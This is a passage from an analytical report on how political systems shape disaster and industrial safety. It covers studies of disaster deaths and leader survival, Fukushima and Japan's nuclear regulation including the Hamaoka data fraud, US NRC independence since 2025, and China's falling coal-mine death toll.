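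The illustration assumes that supporters face the same risk as everyone else. If all 100,000 members of the small coalition lived beside the plant and were certain to be hit by any accident, each would gain 50 from prevention, still far less than 1,000 in cash. They would prefer prevention only if each valued the loss at more than a million. People may well value their own lives that highly, so even a very small coalition might pay to prevent an accident that would kill its members.

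### Do fewer people die where coalitions are larger?

Quiroz Flores and Smith, a co-author of the 2003 book, tested the theory using the EM-DAT disaster database and a score for coalition size from 0 to 1. The score reflects how a country chooses its leaders and how openly people can compete for power. Western European democracies score 1, newer democracies such as Indonesia 0.75, monarchies such as Saudi Arabia 0.25, and most military regimes 0.

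In a first comparison of countries in the same region and year, fewer people died in disasters where coalitions were larger. Higher income went with fewer deaths in large-coalition countries but not in those with the smallest coalitions, as one would expect if autocrats keep extra revenue for their supporters.

The link between coalition size and deaths disappeared when Quiroz Flores and Smith used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. In that comparison, a doubling of income was associated with roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer deaths, though the evidence was weak.

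They argue that the original result disappeared because political institutions seldom change. This is reasonable, since a country that was a democracy throughout the period provides no evidence of what happens when a coalition grows. A statistical method designed for slow-changing variables restored the result. But that method relies mostly on comparisons between countries like Norway and Burma, which differ in far more than coalition size.

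Measuring protection directly avoids the problem of unreliable death counts. Quiroz Flores (2015), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, counted countries' sea-level monitoring stations, which help warn of tsunamis and other ocean hazards. Large-coalition countries had more of them, as did countries with capitals near the coast, whatever their political system. Leaders thus seem to provide more protection when the people they depend on are themselves in danger, much as the managers at Mayak protected the closed city better than the villages. However, the stations are a modest form of protection, and they also serve scientific research, so a country may have many for reasons unrelated to safety.

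*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025), led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is the most recent large study. It covers 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018 and uses satellite maps to establish which areas flooded and how many people the water reached, so its data could include floods that did little harm, which EM-DAT leaves out.

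The study tested six political indicators: two of democracy, two of institutional quality, and two of armed conflict. Conflict was the best predictor of how many people died. Democracy had a modest effect on average but a larger one in the deadliest floods, which are closer to the catastrophes this report covers.

Vesco and colleagues then used the model to predict deaths in floods from 2015 to 2018. The average prediction was about 93 deaths per flood with each country's actual political conditions, and about 48 with New Zealand's values for all six indicators. The reduction ranged from 4% to 48%, depending on which indicators they changed.

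This is good evidence that politics affects who survives a flood, but it is less informative about Soviet-type states. The Soviet Union of the 1970s had a functioning bureaucracy and no civil war, so it already had some of the advantages that New Zealand's values represent in the model. One of their examples does concern engineering. In September 2023 dams collapsed in north-east Libya after exceptional rain, and more than 10,000 people may have died. Experts blamed years of civil war and neglected maintenance, which had left nobody able to look after the dams, regardless of leaders' incentives.

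In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) found that more democratic countries had fewer people affected by natural disasters only if their institutions worked well. Where institutions were weak, with corrupt or incompetent officials, more people seemed to be affected in democracies than in authoritarian states. They argue that elections create a demand for protection, but only a competent administration can supply it. Part of the result may reflect better counting where the press is free, but their explanation fits Bhopal, where an elected government had far too few factory inspectors.

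### What disasters do to leaders

If democratic leaders protect people because they fear for their jobs, those who let many people die should lose office more often. Quiroz Flores and Smith followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 and estimated how disasters and deaths changed the rate at which they lost power:

| Event | Most autocratic systems | Most democratic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five disasters in a year, no deaths | risk of removal about 20% higher | about 7% lower |
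| 10,000 deaths in those disasters | hardly any further change | risk nearly doubles |

Democratic leaders lose office far more often than autocrats in any case, so these percentages apply to very different starting points.

The theory predicts that deaths will matter little to an autocrat, because most of the dead are not supporters. A disaster can still endanger the autocrat if it weakens the police and crowds angry survivors into camps where they can organise. Quiroz Flores and Smith cite Cyclone Nargis, which struck Burma in 2008. Within a week the army was driving survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. The data on protests fit this account fairly well. In the most autocratic countries, each extra disaster was associated with about 2% more anti-government demonstrations, while the number of deaths had no clear association with them. In democracies, more deaths were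 associated with more protest in most versions of the analysis, but not in the two that used a simple count of demonstrations.

The estimate for 10,000 deaths goes well beyond most of the data, since only about one in 480 democratic cases had a toll that high. It also depends on the model's use of the logarithm of deaths, which may not match how voters react. Going from no deaths to 100 raises a democratic leader's risk by roughly 40% in the model, and going from 100 to 10,000 raises it by about 40% again.

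A larger problem is that the strongest evidence for the incentives explanation depends on how the coalition is measured. Quiroz Flores and Smith report similar results when they replace their coalition score with a closely related one, a standard score for democracy. The effect of disasters on autocrats does hold up, but the special effect of deaths on democratic leaders does not. With the democracy score, 10,000 deaths are associated with a rise in the risk of removal of about 29% in the most democratic countries and 37% in the most autocratic, a difference well within the margin of error.

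Political scientists had already argued about this measure. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) examined the 2003 book's claim that most of democracy's apparent effects are really due to coalition size. Showing this requires holding democracy constant while coalition size varies, but they argued that the book's statistical procedure in effect left democracy out.

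To see why this matters, suppose that an outcome such as public spending depends on coalition size W and on other features of democracy D, so that

outcome = bW + cD

and that D tends to be higher by d for each unit of W. An analysis that omits D will estimate the effect of W as b + cd. Even if coalition size does nothing and b is zero, it will appear to have an effect of cd. The authors of the book published a reply in the same journal.

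This dispute bears on whether incentives or secrecy explains differences in safety. Free newspapers, independent courts and competitive elections usually come together, so comparisons between whole countries can hardly separate the effect of a free press from that of a large coalition. A study of Indian states by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess comes closer, because the states share a constitution. According to Quiroz Flores and Smith, it found that state governments responded more to disasters where people had better access to information and where elections held politicians more accountable. These findings suggest that both incentives and information matter.

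Rainfall records provide a check that does not depend on how governments report disasters. In *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues matched these records to about 1,500 leaders between 1950 and 2010. They calculated the chance that a leader would leave office within four years by regular means, such as an election or a party's own procedures. In the most autocratic systems, the chance was 9.6% with very low rainfall and 20.4% with very high rainfall. In the most democratic systems, it barely changed, from 62.4% to 60.6%. They found that drought had no clear effect, and that heavy rain had no clear effect on coups and other irregular removals. A country's wealth did not change the results.

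Smirnov and colleagues did not use country fixed effects, so differences between rainy and dry countries could affect the comparison. But the pattern held when they measured how far each year's rain departed from the country's own average. Their study confirms that disasters threaten autocrats more than democratic leaders. They deliberately left out casualties, so the study does not test whether deaths endanger democratic leaders.

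The rainfall result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, because an autocrat whose chance of losing office doubles in wet years would seem to have a strong reason to build flood defences. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the ruling group may replace the leader because this is a cheaper way to calm the public. Replacing the leader would ease some of the anger while leaving the same people in control and the flood defences unchanged. This is plausible, but their data do not show why the leaders left.

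The evidence from elections is somewhat different. Ahlerup (2013), in *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover*, studied 212 elections for directly chosen leaders in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007. Each additional disaster was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the chance that a party of a different ideology would take over. The rise was almost 9 points in the less democratic countries, but it largely disappeared in highly democratic ones. For earthquakes and similar disasters, the rise was about 20 points. The estimate was even larger when Ahlerup used strong earth tremors to predict these disasters, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the result. However, only 33 of the elections took place in a year with such a disaster.

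All of these countries held competitive elections, so none was a Soviet-type state at the time. Even so, the study shows that voters in weak democracies punish governments after disasters, apparently without first judging how well the leaders had prepared. Ahlerup also points out that Quiroz Flores and Smith's account does not explain why disasters should help democratic leaders. If voters judged only how well a government had protected them, a disaster with few deaths should make no difference.

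### Voters who reward relief

Disasters can help elected leaders, probably in part because they give leaders a chance to hand out money. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage.

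The delay before the benefits arrive is probably only part of the problem, since by their figures more than $7 of the $15 came within a single election cycle, early enough for a president to claim credit. Healy and Malhotra think voters seldom see preparedness work and cannot know how bad a disaster would have been without it. Relief is easier to notice, and journalists report it. It is also mostly direct payments, which makes it closer to a private good. American politicians take advantage of this. One study that Healy and Malhotra cite attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief to political considerations rather than need.

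A large coalition gives a leader less reason to provide public goods if its members don't notice the benefits. Suppose a leader has 50 million supporters, and each would gain 5 units of benefit from disaster prevention but only 2 from cash. The leader would choose prevention if supporters noticed the full gain. If they noticed less than 40% of it, prevention would seem worth less to them than the cash, and the leader would lose support by providing it.

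Actual spending is even more lopsided. Between 1985 and 2010, the US government spent 3% of its disaster money on preparedness and 97% on relief, according to WashU (2021), which describes research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel. Bechtel attributes voters' reluctance to misconceptions and a lack of information about what preparedness achieves. People who had been through disasters were apparently not much better informed. If Bechtel is right, voters might support more prevention once somebody explained the benefits.

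Other researchers doubt that voters are so shortsighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could improve their chances of re-election by funding it. Both findings may be right, because people can favour a policy without noticing which politician provided it. A president who judged only by past election results would still have learned to send help quickly and leave prevention to others.

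Authoritarian governments can win approval for relief too. Quiroz Flores and Smith write that the Chinese government ran an internationally praised relief operation after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, partly because it feared protest in an important province. Ahlbom and Povitkina note that thousands of children died in the earthquake because their schools were badly built. Making those schools safer would have cost money years before the earthquake, when no foreign reporters were watching.

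### From floods to reactors

Applying these results to technological accidents requires caution. Leaders cannot prevent an earthquake, so studies of natural disasters measure how well they limit deaths. But a government can prevent a reactor explosion. If the findings on leaders' survival applied literally to preventable accidents, they would imply the opposite of what the incentives explanation requires. Disasters endanger autocrats even when nobody dies, so autocrats should work hard to prevent accidents, while elected leaders should have little to fear from accidents that kill few people.

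That reading is probably too literal. Voters are less likely to forgive a government for a faulty reactor than for a storm, and an industrial accident need not create camps full of survivors. But the reading does show that studies of natural disasters provide little evidence about whether a leader will pay for a safer reactor, and the regressions on technological disasters do not settle the question either.

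Nuclear accidents also test leaders in front of voters or supporters far less often than natural disasters do. The average country in Quiroz Flores and Smith's data had 2.4 natural disasters a year, so the public could learn something about a government's competence within one term. At the worldwide rate of one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years, a country with 20 reactors would have about a 4% chance of a core melt during a leader's eight years in office. A leader could therefore save money on safety for an entire career and probably never face the consequences.

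A long-serving autocrat is somewhat more likely to face a core melt while in office. Over 16 years, a group of 20 reactors would have about an 8% chance of one. If autocrats stay in power twice as long as democratic leaders, they should have more reason to care about rare accidents, although an 8% chance is still low enough to ignore. Selectorate theory emphasises how many people a leader must please, but how long the leader expects to stay in power also matters.

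Leaders can also hide technological accidents much more easily than earthquakes. If an autocrat expects to conceal nine accidents out of ten, the expected political damage from poor safety is only a tenth of what it would be if every accident became known. Censorship therefore weakens a leader's incentive to prevent accidents, as the Kyshtym explosion showed. Studies of natural disasters largely avoid this problem because they cover events that are difficult to hide.

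Death tolls are a poor guide to how the public reacts to nuclear accidents. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, fewer than many floods do. Three Mile Island killed nobody immediately, yet American regulators and companies changed more after it than many governments do after a deadly storm. The economy and the hostages in Iran are much more likely reasons for President Carter's defeat in the next election than the accident. A study that looked only at whether leaders stayed in office would have missed the reforms.

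The finding about coastal capitals suggests a way to test the theory on reactors. If small coalitions protect their own members, Soviet leaders should have insisted on safer designs near the cities where senior officials lived. Yet planners built the first RBMKs near Leningrad. The people in charge may have cared little about their colleagues there, but more likely they did not at first know how dangerous the reactor was, because the designers' own documents were wrong about the void coefficient. If so, self-interest could not have led them to demand a safer design.

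## Fukushima and the independence of nuclear regulators in democracies, 2011 to 2026

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could rise more than 15 metres at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO did not act on the figure, and three years later a wave nearly as high flooded the plant. Throughout this period, Japan had contested elections, a free press and independent courts.

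### From the earthquake to three meltdowns

At 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the backup diesel generators started as designed.

About 50 minutes later the largest wave came over the sea wall. It flooded some of the batteries, as well as the generators and switchboards, most of which were on low floors near the shore. One air-cooled generator at unit 6 survived and kept units 5 and 6 safe. At units 1 to 4 the control rooms went dark, and workers took batteries from cars to power the instruments.

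The three reactors that had been running each had a last backup cooling system that did not need the generators. Unit 1's system condensed steam from the reactor in a tank and returned it as water. Its valves closed when the control power failed, and for hours the crew did not realise that it had stopped working. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from the reactor, and these kept working longer.

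| Unit | Last cooling stopped | Core began to melt | Explosion in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | within about an hour of the earthquake | evening of 11 March | 12 March |
| 3 | early on 13 March | morning of 13 March | 14 March |
| 2 | about midday on 14 March | evening of 14 March | none, but the containment leaked badly on 15 March |

As at Three Mile Island, the overheated fuel produced hydrogen. At Fukushima the hydrogen leaked out of the containments, collected under the roofs of the reactor buildings and exploded. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but hydrogen reached its building from unit 3 through shared pipes and exploded on 15 March. The blasts injured workers and wrecked hoses and cables that crews had just laid, which delayed cooling of the other reactors.

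Fukushima's containments were small and relied on a pool of water to condense steam. In 1972, Stephen Hanauer had wanted American regulators to stop approving this kind of design. A larger containment would have given the crews more time, though probably no containment could have held indefinitely without cooling.

### The wave that TEPCO had calculated

Fukushima Daiichi's sea wall was built for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the actual wave was more than 13 metres high, according to Star-Advertiser's *IAEA*, an Associated Press report. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off the coast. The panel estimated the chance of this happening within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any one stretch, such as the one off Fukushima.

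TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the plant in 2008 and got a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. That July Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask a civil engineering society for further study instead of starting work on a wall. The engineers had told him that a wall could cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. TEPCO was already losing money because an earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

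The government later put the cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. If a wall had cost 50 billion yen and worked, it would have been worth building as long as the chance of such a flood during the plant's remaining life was above

50 billion / 23.4 trillion ≈ 0.2%

so even someone who thought the panel's 6% ten times too high should have paid for it. But TEPCO could not lose more than it owned, and the state had to rescue it after the accident. The company's managers therefore had less reason to build a wall than the country did.

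The executives' defence is partly convincing. Seismologists disagreed about the forecast, and a wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready by March 2011. The predicted wave was highest at the southern end of the site, while the real one came over the whole eastern side. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court relied partly on this difference when it ruled that the state did not owe the evacuees compensation. One of the four judges dissented, partly because the company could also have made its buildings watertight. I don't think the executives have a good answer to that objection, because watertight doors and a generator on the hill behind the plant would have helped whatever direction the water came from.

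### Onagawa, nearer the epicentre

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres further north, was closer to the earthquake and met a wave of similar height. Its reactors shut down safely, and an IAEA team found the plant's structures "remarkably undamaged" in 2012, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.7 metres above the sea, although early estimates put the typical tsunami there at three metres. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater. Both heights come from NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan's Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*.

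The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) points out that the two plants were of similar age and had the same type of reactor and the same regulator. Neither technology nor the form of government can therefore explain why only one flooded. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) gives much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, Tohoku Electric's vice-president from 1960 to 1975, who insisted on protection against natural disasters. Similarly, the filters at Windscale depended on the persistence of one senior man, John Cockcroft.

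Tohoku Electric may also have had stronger reasons than TEPCO to be careful. Its plant stood in the region it supplied, on a coast with a long history of tsunamis, while TEPCO's customers lived around Tokyo, more than 200 kilometres from the people its reactors endangered.

Onagawa was also lucky. The coast there sank by about a metre during the earthquake, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), two Tohoku Electric engineers, acknowledge that the earthquake and tsunami damaged some of the plant's facilities. The regulator had accepted site heights of both 10 metres and 14.7 metres on the same stretch of coast, in effect leaving the decision to the companies.

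### The parliamentary inquiry

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created its own commission (NAIIC) under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the first of its kind in the country's constitutional history. The commission could demand documents and ask parliament to use its legal powers to obtain evidence. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and broadcast nearly all of its meetings. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in July 2012, calls the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen.

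The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. NAIIC described regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Regulators had told the companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

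After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. The Japanese agency learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO, just as an office that received the warning from Davis-Besse had not forwarded it. NAIIC thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

An earlier case shows how close the agency and the company were. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the government that the company had falsified records of cracks, and officials gave TEPCO his name. The falsification became public only in 2002, when TEPCO's president resigned and the company had to shut its reactors for checks.

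In the English edition of the report, Kurokawa traced the disaster to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have acted the same way. Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist, objected that this let the decision-makers escape responsibility. The Onagawa case supports his objection, because Hirai came from the same culture as TEPCO's managers but acted differently. The American and Soviet cases support it too, because engineers in quite different cultures also failed to overrule their superiors.

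TEPCO gave a better explanation in October 2012, when an internal reform group admitted that the company had feared new safety measures would alarm local residents and strengthen lawsuits against its plants. For years it had told the public that the reactors were already safe, and a large new wall would have suggested otherwise. Public opinion had therefore made TEPCO less willing to improve the plant.

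### Evacuation, deaths and cost

The government ordered people within three kilometres to leave at 9:23 that evening, less than seven hours after the earthquake. It extended the zone to 20 kilometres the next day. This was much faster than the 36 hours at Pripyat, but NAIIC found that only a fifth of residents in the town beside the plant knew of the accident when the first order came. Officials had computer forecasts of where radioactive material might go but did not publish them promptly. Some families fled north-west, into the most contaminated area. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use it.

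*Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that about 160,000 people fled and that some areas are still unlivable. Nobody died of radiation sickness. In 2018 the government accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as an occupational illness, although such decisions do not require proof that radiation was the cause. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to their radiation exposure.

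The evacuation killed people. NAIIC counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among patients from hospitals and care homes, some of whom spent many hours on buses without medical care. Officials have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, though this count includes people who lost their homes in the tsunami. Staying indoors for a few days would probably have been safer for the frailest patients than an improvised evacuation.

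### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The judges found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty to be liable.

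The judges were answering a narrower question than NAIIC, so their rulings do not necessarily contradict its findings. A criminal court needs strong proof before it punishes a person, even if a 6% risk of catastrophe should be enough to make a safety engineer act. If courts will punish managers only for ignoring dangers that were nearly certain, the fear of trial will do little to prevent rare accidents, so a regulator has to press managers to act earlier.

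### Japan's new regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), whose five commissioners need parliament's consent to be appointed. The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA issued stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to both existing and new reactors.

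The NRA has used its power to stop reactors. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failures there, and it lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. In 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the new rules.

Only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted by mid-2026, and companies are dismantling more than 20. Imported gas and coal replaced much of the lost electricity, so the closures raised prices and added to air pollution. TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's unit 6 in early 2026, with filtered vents and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions. Unit 7's restart will be delayed by more than a year because TEPCO is behind in building a required anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir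 yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

The government has also put pressure on the NRA. It wanted to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time spent idle, and the NRA approved the necessary rules in February 2023 by four votes to one, rather than by the more usual unanimous vote. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said publicly that the change did not improve safety.

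### The falsified earthquakes at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors and had to show the Nuclear Regulation Authority how strongly an earthquake might shake the site.

The company told the NRA that it had generated 20 simulated earthquakes and chosen the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees actually picked the earthquake they wanted first, then found 19 others that made it look average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair set of simulations averaged 1,000 units of shaking and the company preferred 800. It could pick one simulation at 800 and add 19 others that also averaged about 800. The calculation would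 look sound to the NRA unless it also saw the simulations the company had left out.

A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), the committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012 and that senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application. The investigators did not directly link the president or chairman to the falsification, but Chubu's leaders, like Thiokol's managers before the Challenger launch, had made clear which answer they wanted.

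The NRA had reviewed the application for years without detecting the fraud, and learned of it from a whistleblower. It suspended the review in December 2025. Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reports that the company expected a special loss of 380 billion yen. The personal penalties were much lighter. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the company asked Satoru Katsuno, its president at the time of the misconduct, to voluntarily return the equivalent of three months' pay. On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the regulator had put the case in the most serious of its four categories, according to *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Zhang, 2026).

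The reactors were idle throughout, so the fraud harmed nobody. Under the old system, officials had given a whistleblower's name to the company he accused. The new regulator investigated the company instead, which is an improvement, but it still depended on an insider willing to speak up.

### The American regulator since 2025

While Japan tried to keep its regulator apart from the promoters of nuclear power, the United States began to bring the NRC under closer presidential control. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules and required deadlines of at most 18 months for decisions on new reactors. On 13 June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no president had fired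 a commissioner since the agency began work in 1975.

The law had been understood to protect commissioners from dismissal over policy. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that a president may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. The court made an exception for the central bank.

The NRC has meanwhile been rewriting its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called the overhaul possibly the most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC completed a rule that lets companies rely on tests and approvals from the Energy Department or the military. In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor experts to new kinds of technology and important safety questions.

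Supporters argue that slow licensing also does harm. According to the order, the NRC was to blame for approving too few reactors in recent decades, and each unbuilt reactor may leave a coal or gas plant running. Many new designs are smaller than existing reactors and may be safer. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the October rule would make reviews more efficient. Applicants must still explain how their commercial reactor differs from the one tested. The chairman of the expert committee also supported the change to its role, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

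There is also a democratic argument for presidential control, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. After Hanson's dismissal, a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

Critics reply that Congress separated the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power for good reason. Hanson called its independence a "purposeful lesson learned" from the Atomic Energy Commission (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Nearly 30 former NRC officials and employees condemned his dismissal, Gardner reported for Reuters. The critics have a more specific reason to worry about the October rule, in which the NRC explains that, under the order, its reviews of designs already tested by the Energy Department should not revisit risks the department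 has addressed. Because the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, part of the safety review may return to the kind of body Congress took it from in 1974.

The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless other institutions do more. Courts can still overturn a licence that breaks the law, Congress can hold hearings, and insurers can raise premiums. The essay also says the industry has long relied on the NRC to judge what is safe. This seems too harsh on the owners of existing plants, who have inspected one another through INPO since 1979, but it may well be true of young companies that have never run a reactor.

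Accident statistics will not settle the dispute soon. The United States has about 94 power reactors. The past worldwide rate is one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years, which is probably too high for American reactors. Even at that rate, the country would have a 78% chance of going a decade without a core melt. If the new policy doubled that rate, the chance would still be 60%.

### What elections do not provide

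Japanese voters could not have demanded a higher sea wall at Fukushima, because they did not know about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate. They also did not clearly punish the politicians responsible for the old regulator. In December 2012 they returned the Liberal Democratic Party to power with a large majority, although it had governed for almost all of the years from 1955 to 2009, while Japan built its reactors. Other issues mattered in that election, as they had in India's election after Bhopal.

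A democracy therefore needs a regulator that watches for such dangers between elections and can close a plant without the approval of the ministry that wants it open. This makes the regulator less answerable to voters. The case for accepting that is much the same as for an independent central bank. Elected leaders benefit from a risky decision at once, while the harm may come under a later government. Parliament can still set the regulator's goals, and courts can still overrule it.

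The NRA's years of reviewing false data at Hamaoka show that formal independence is not enough. A regulator also needs to see the calculations that a company discards, and employees need a safe way to report problems their managers ignore. The regulator must be able to require changes at old plants when new knowledge emerges, since the forecast that worried TEPCO's engineers came three decades after the first reactor at Fukushima started. If the law had required TEPCO to publish its tsunami estimate in 2008, local officials and rival engineers could have asked about the generators in the basement while there was still time to move them.

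## China since 2000: coal mines, nuclear regulation and the Taishan fuel damage

In the early 2000s, about 6,000 Chinese coal miners died in accidents each year. By 2020 the official toll was about 225. The Communist Party governed China throughout, without competitive elections or a free press. Under the incentives explanation, safety depends mainly on how many supporters a ruler needs, so Chinese mines should not have improved this much. If the figures are roughly true, they are strong evidence against that explanation.

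### Can the mining figures be trusted?

Official statistics, rounded, give this picture:

| | 2004 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in coal mines | about 6,000 | about 225 | −96% |
| Coal output, tonnes | about 2 billion | about 3.9 billion | almost doubled |
| Deaths per 100 million tonnes | about 300 | about 6 | −98% |

On these figures, China's rate fell from several times Russia's post-Soviet average of 54 to not far above the American average of 3.5.

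Chinese officials had an incentive to manipulate accident death figures. In 2004 the central government began giving each province yearly "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported. Many provinces reported totals just below a ceiling, and very few reported totals just above one. Actual deaths would not cluster just below a limit set in advance, so some officials must have adjusted their figures.

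This kind of cheating is probably too small to explain the fall. A province slightly over its ceiling needs to hide only a few deaths. If officials had hidden a further 4% of deaths every year from 2004 to 2020 as the ceilings came down, the reported total for 2020 would be about half the true one (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52). The true toll that year would be about 430, still 93% lower than in 2004.

Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, is almost certain that the official data reflect real improvement. China Labour Bulletin reports in *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* that the official figures roughly matched its own map of accidents. This check is useful but imperfect, since an accident that never reached the news could be missing from both.

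Individual accidents do go unreported. In October 2026, a court in Shanxi, the main coal province, sentenced 41 people over iron mines where 48 accidents had killed 54 people since 2006. According to China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026), subcontractors had failed to report some of the accidents, which delayed rescues. Officials have also falsified records. After a collapse at an illegal phosphate mine killed five people in Yunnan in May 2026, two county department heads agreed to report that it had happened two hours later than it did, although police had already logged an emergency call. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) also reports that a local official had led 18 inspections that year without finding any illegal mining.

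### Why fewer miners died

China had about 25,000 coal mines in 2005 and fewer than 5,000 in 2020. Most of those that closed were small. In the early 2000s, mines run by townships and villages produced about a third of the coal but accounted for about 70% of the deaths, which made them nearly five times as deadly per tonne as the larger mines. Deaths per tonne have since fallen by 98%. Moving all production to the larger mines would by itself have cut them by about 55%, so the mines that stayed open must have become more than 20 times safer per tonne.

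Mechanization is part of the reason, because mines that cut coal by machine need fewer people underground for each tonne. Better methane control also helped. According to China Labour Bulletin, officials counted 30 deaths in gas accidents in 2020, about a quarter of the previous year's number. It was the first year since 1949 without a gas accident that killed more than 30 people, the most serious official category.

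Wright attributes much of the improvement to China's economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances, but argues that the state's commitment and policies were central to its speed and scale. The timing supports him. Between October 2004 and February 2005, three gas explosions killed 528 miners, and the Chinese press reported all three. The government then raised its work safety agency to the rank of a ministry. It also ordered officials to give up their shares in coal mines, and thousands admitted to owning some. These shares were private goods that gave local officials a reason to keep dangerous mines open.

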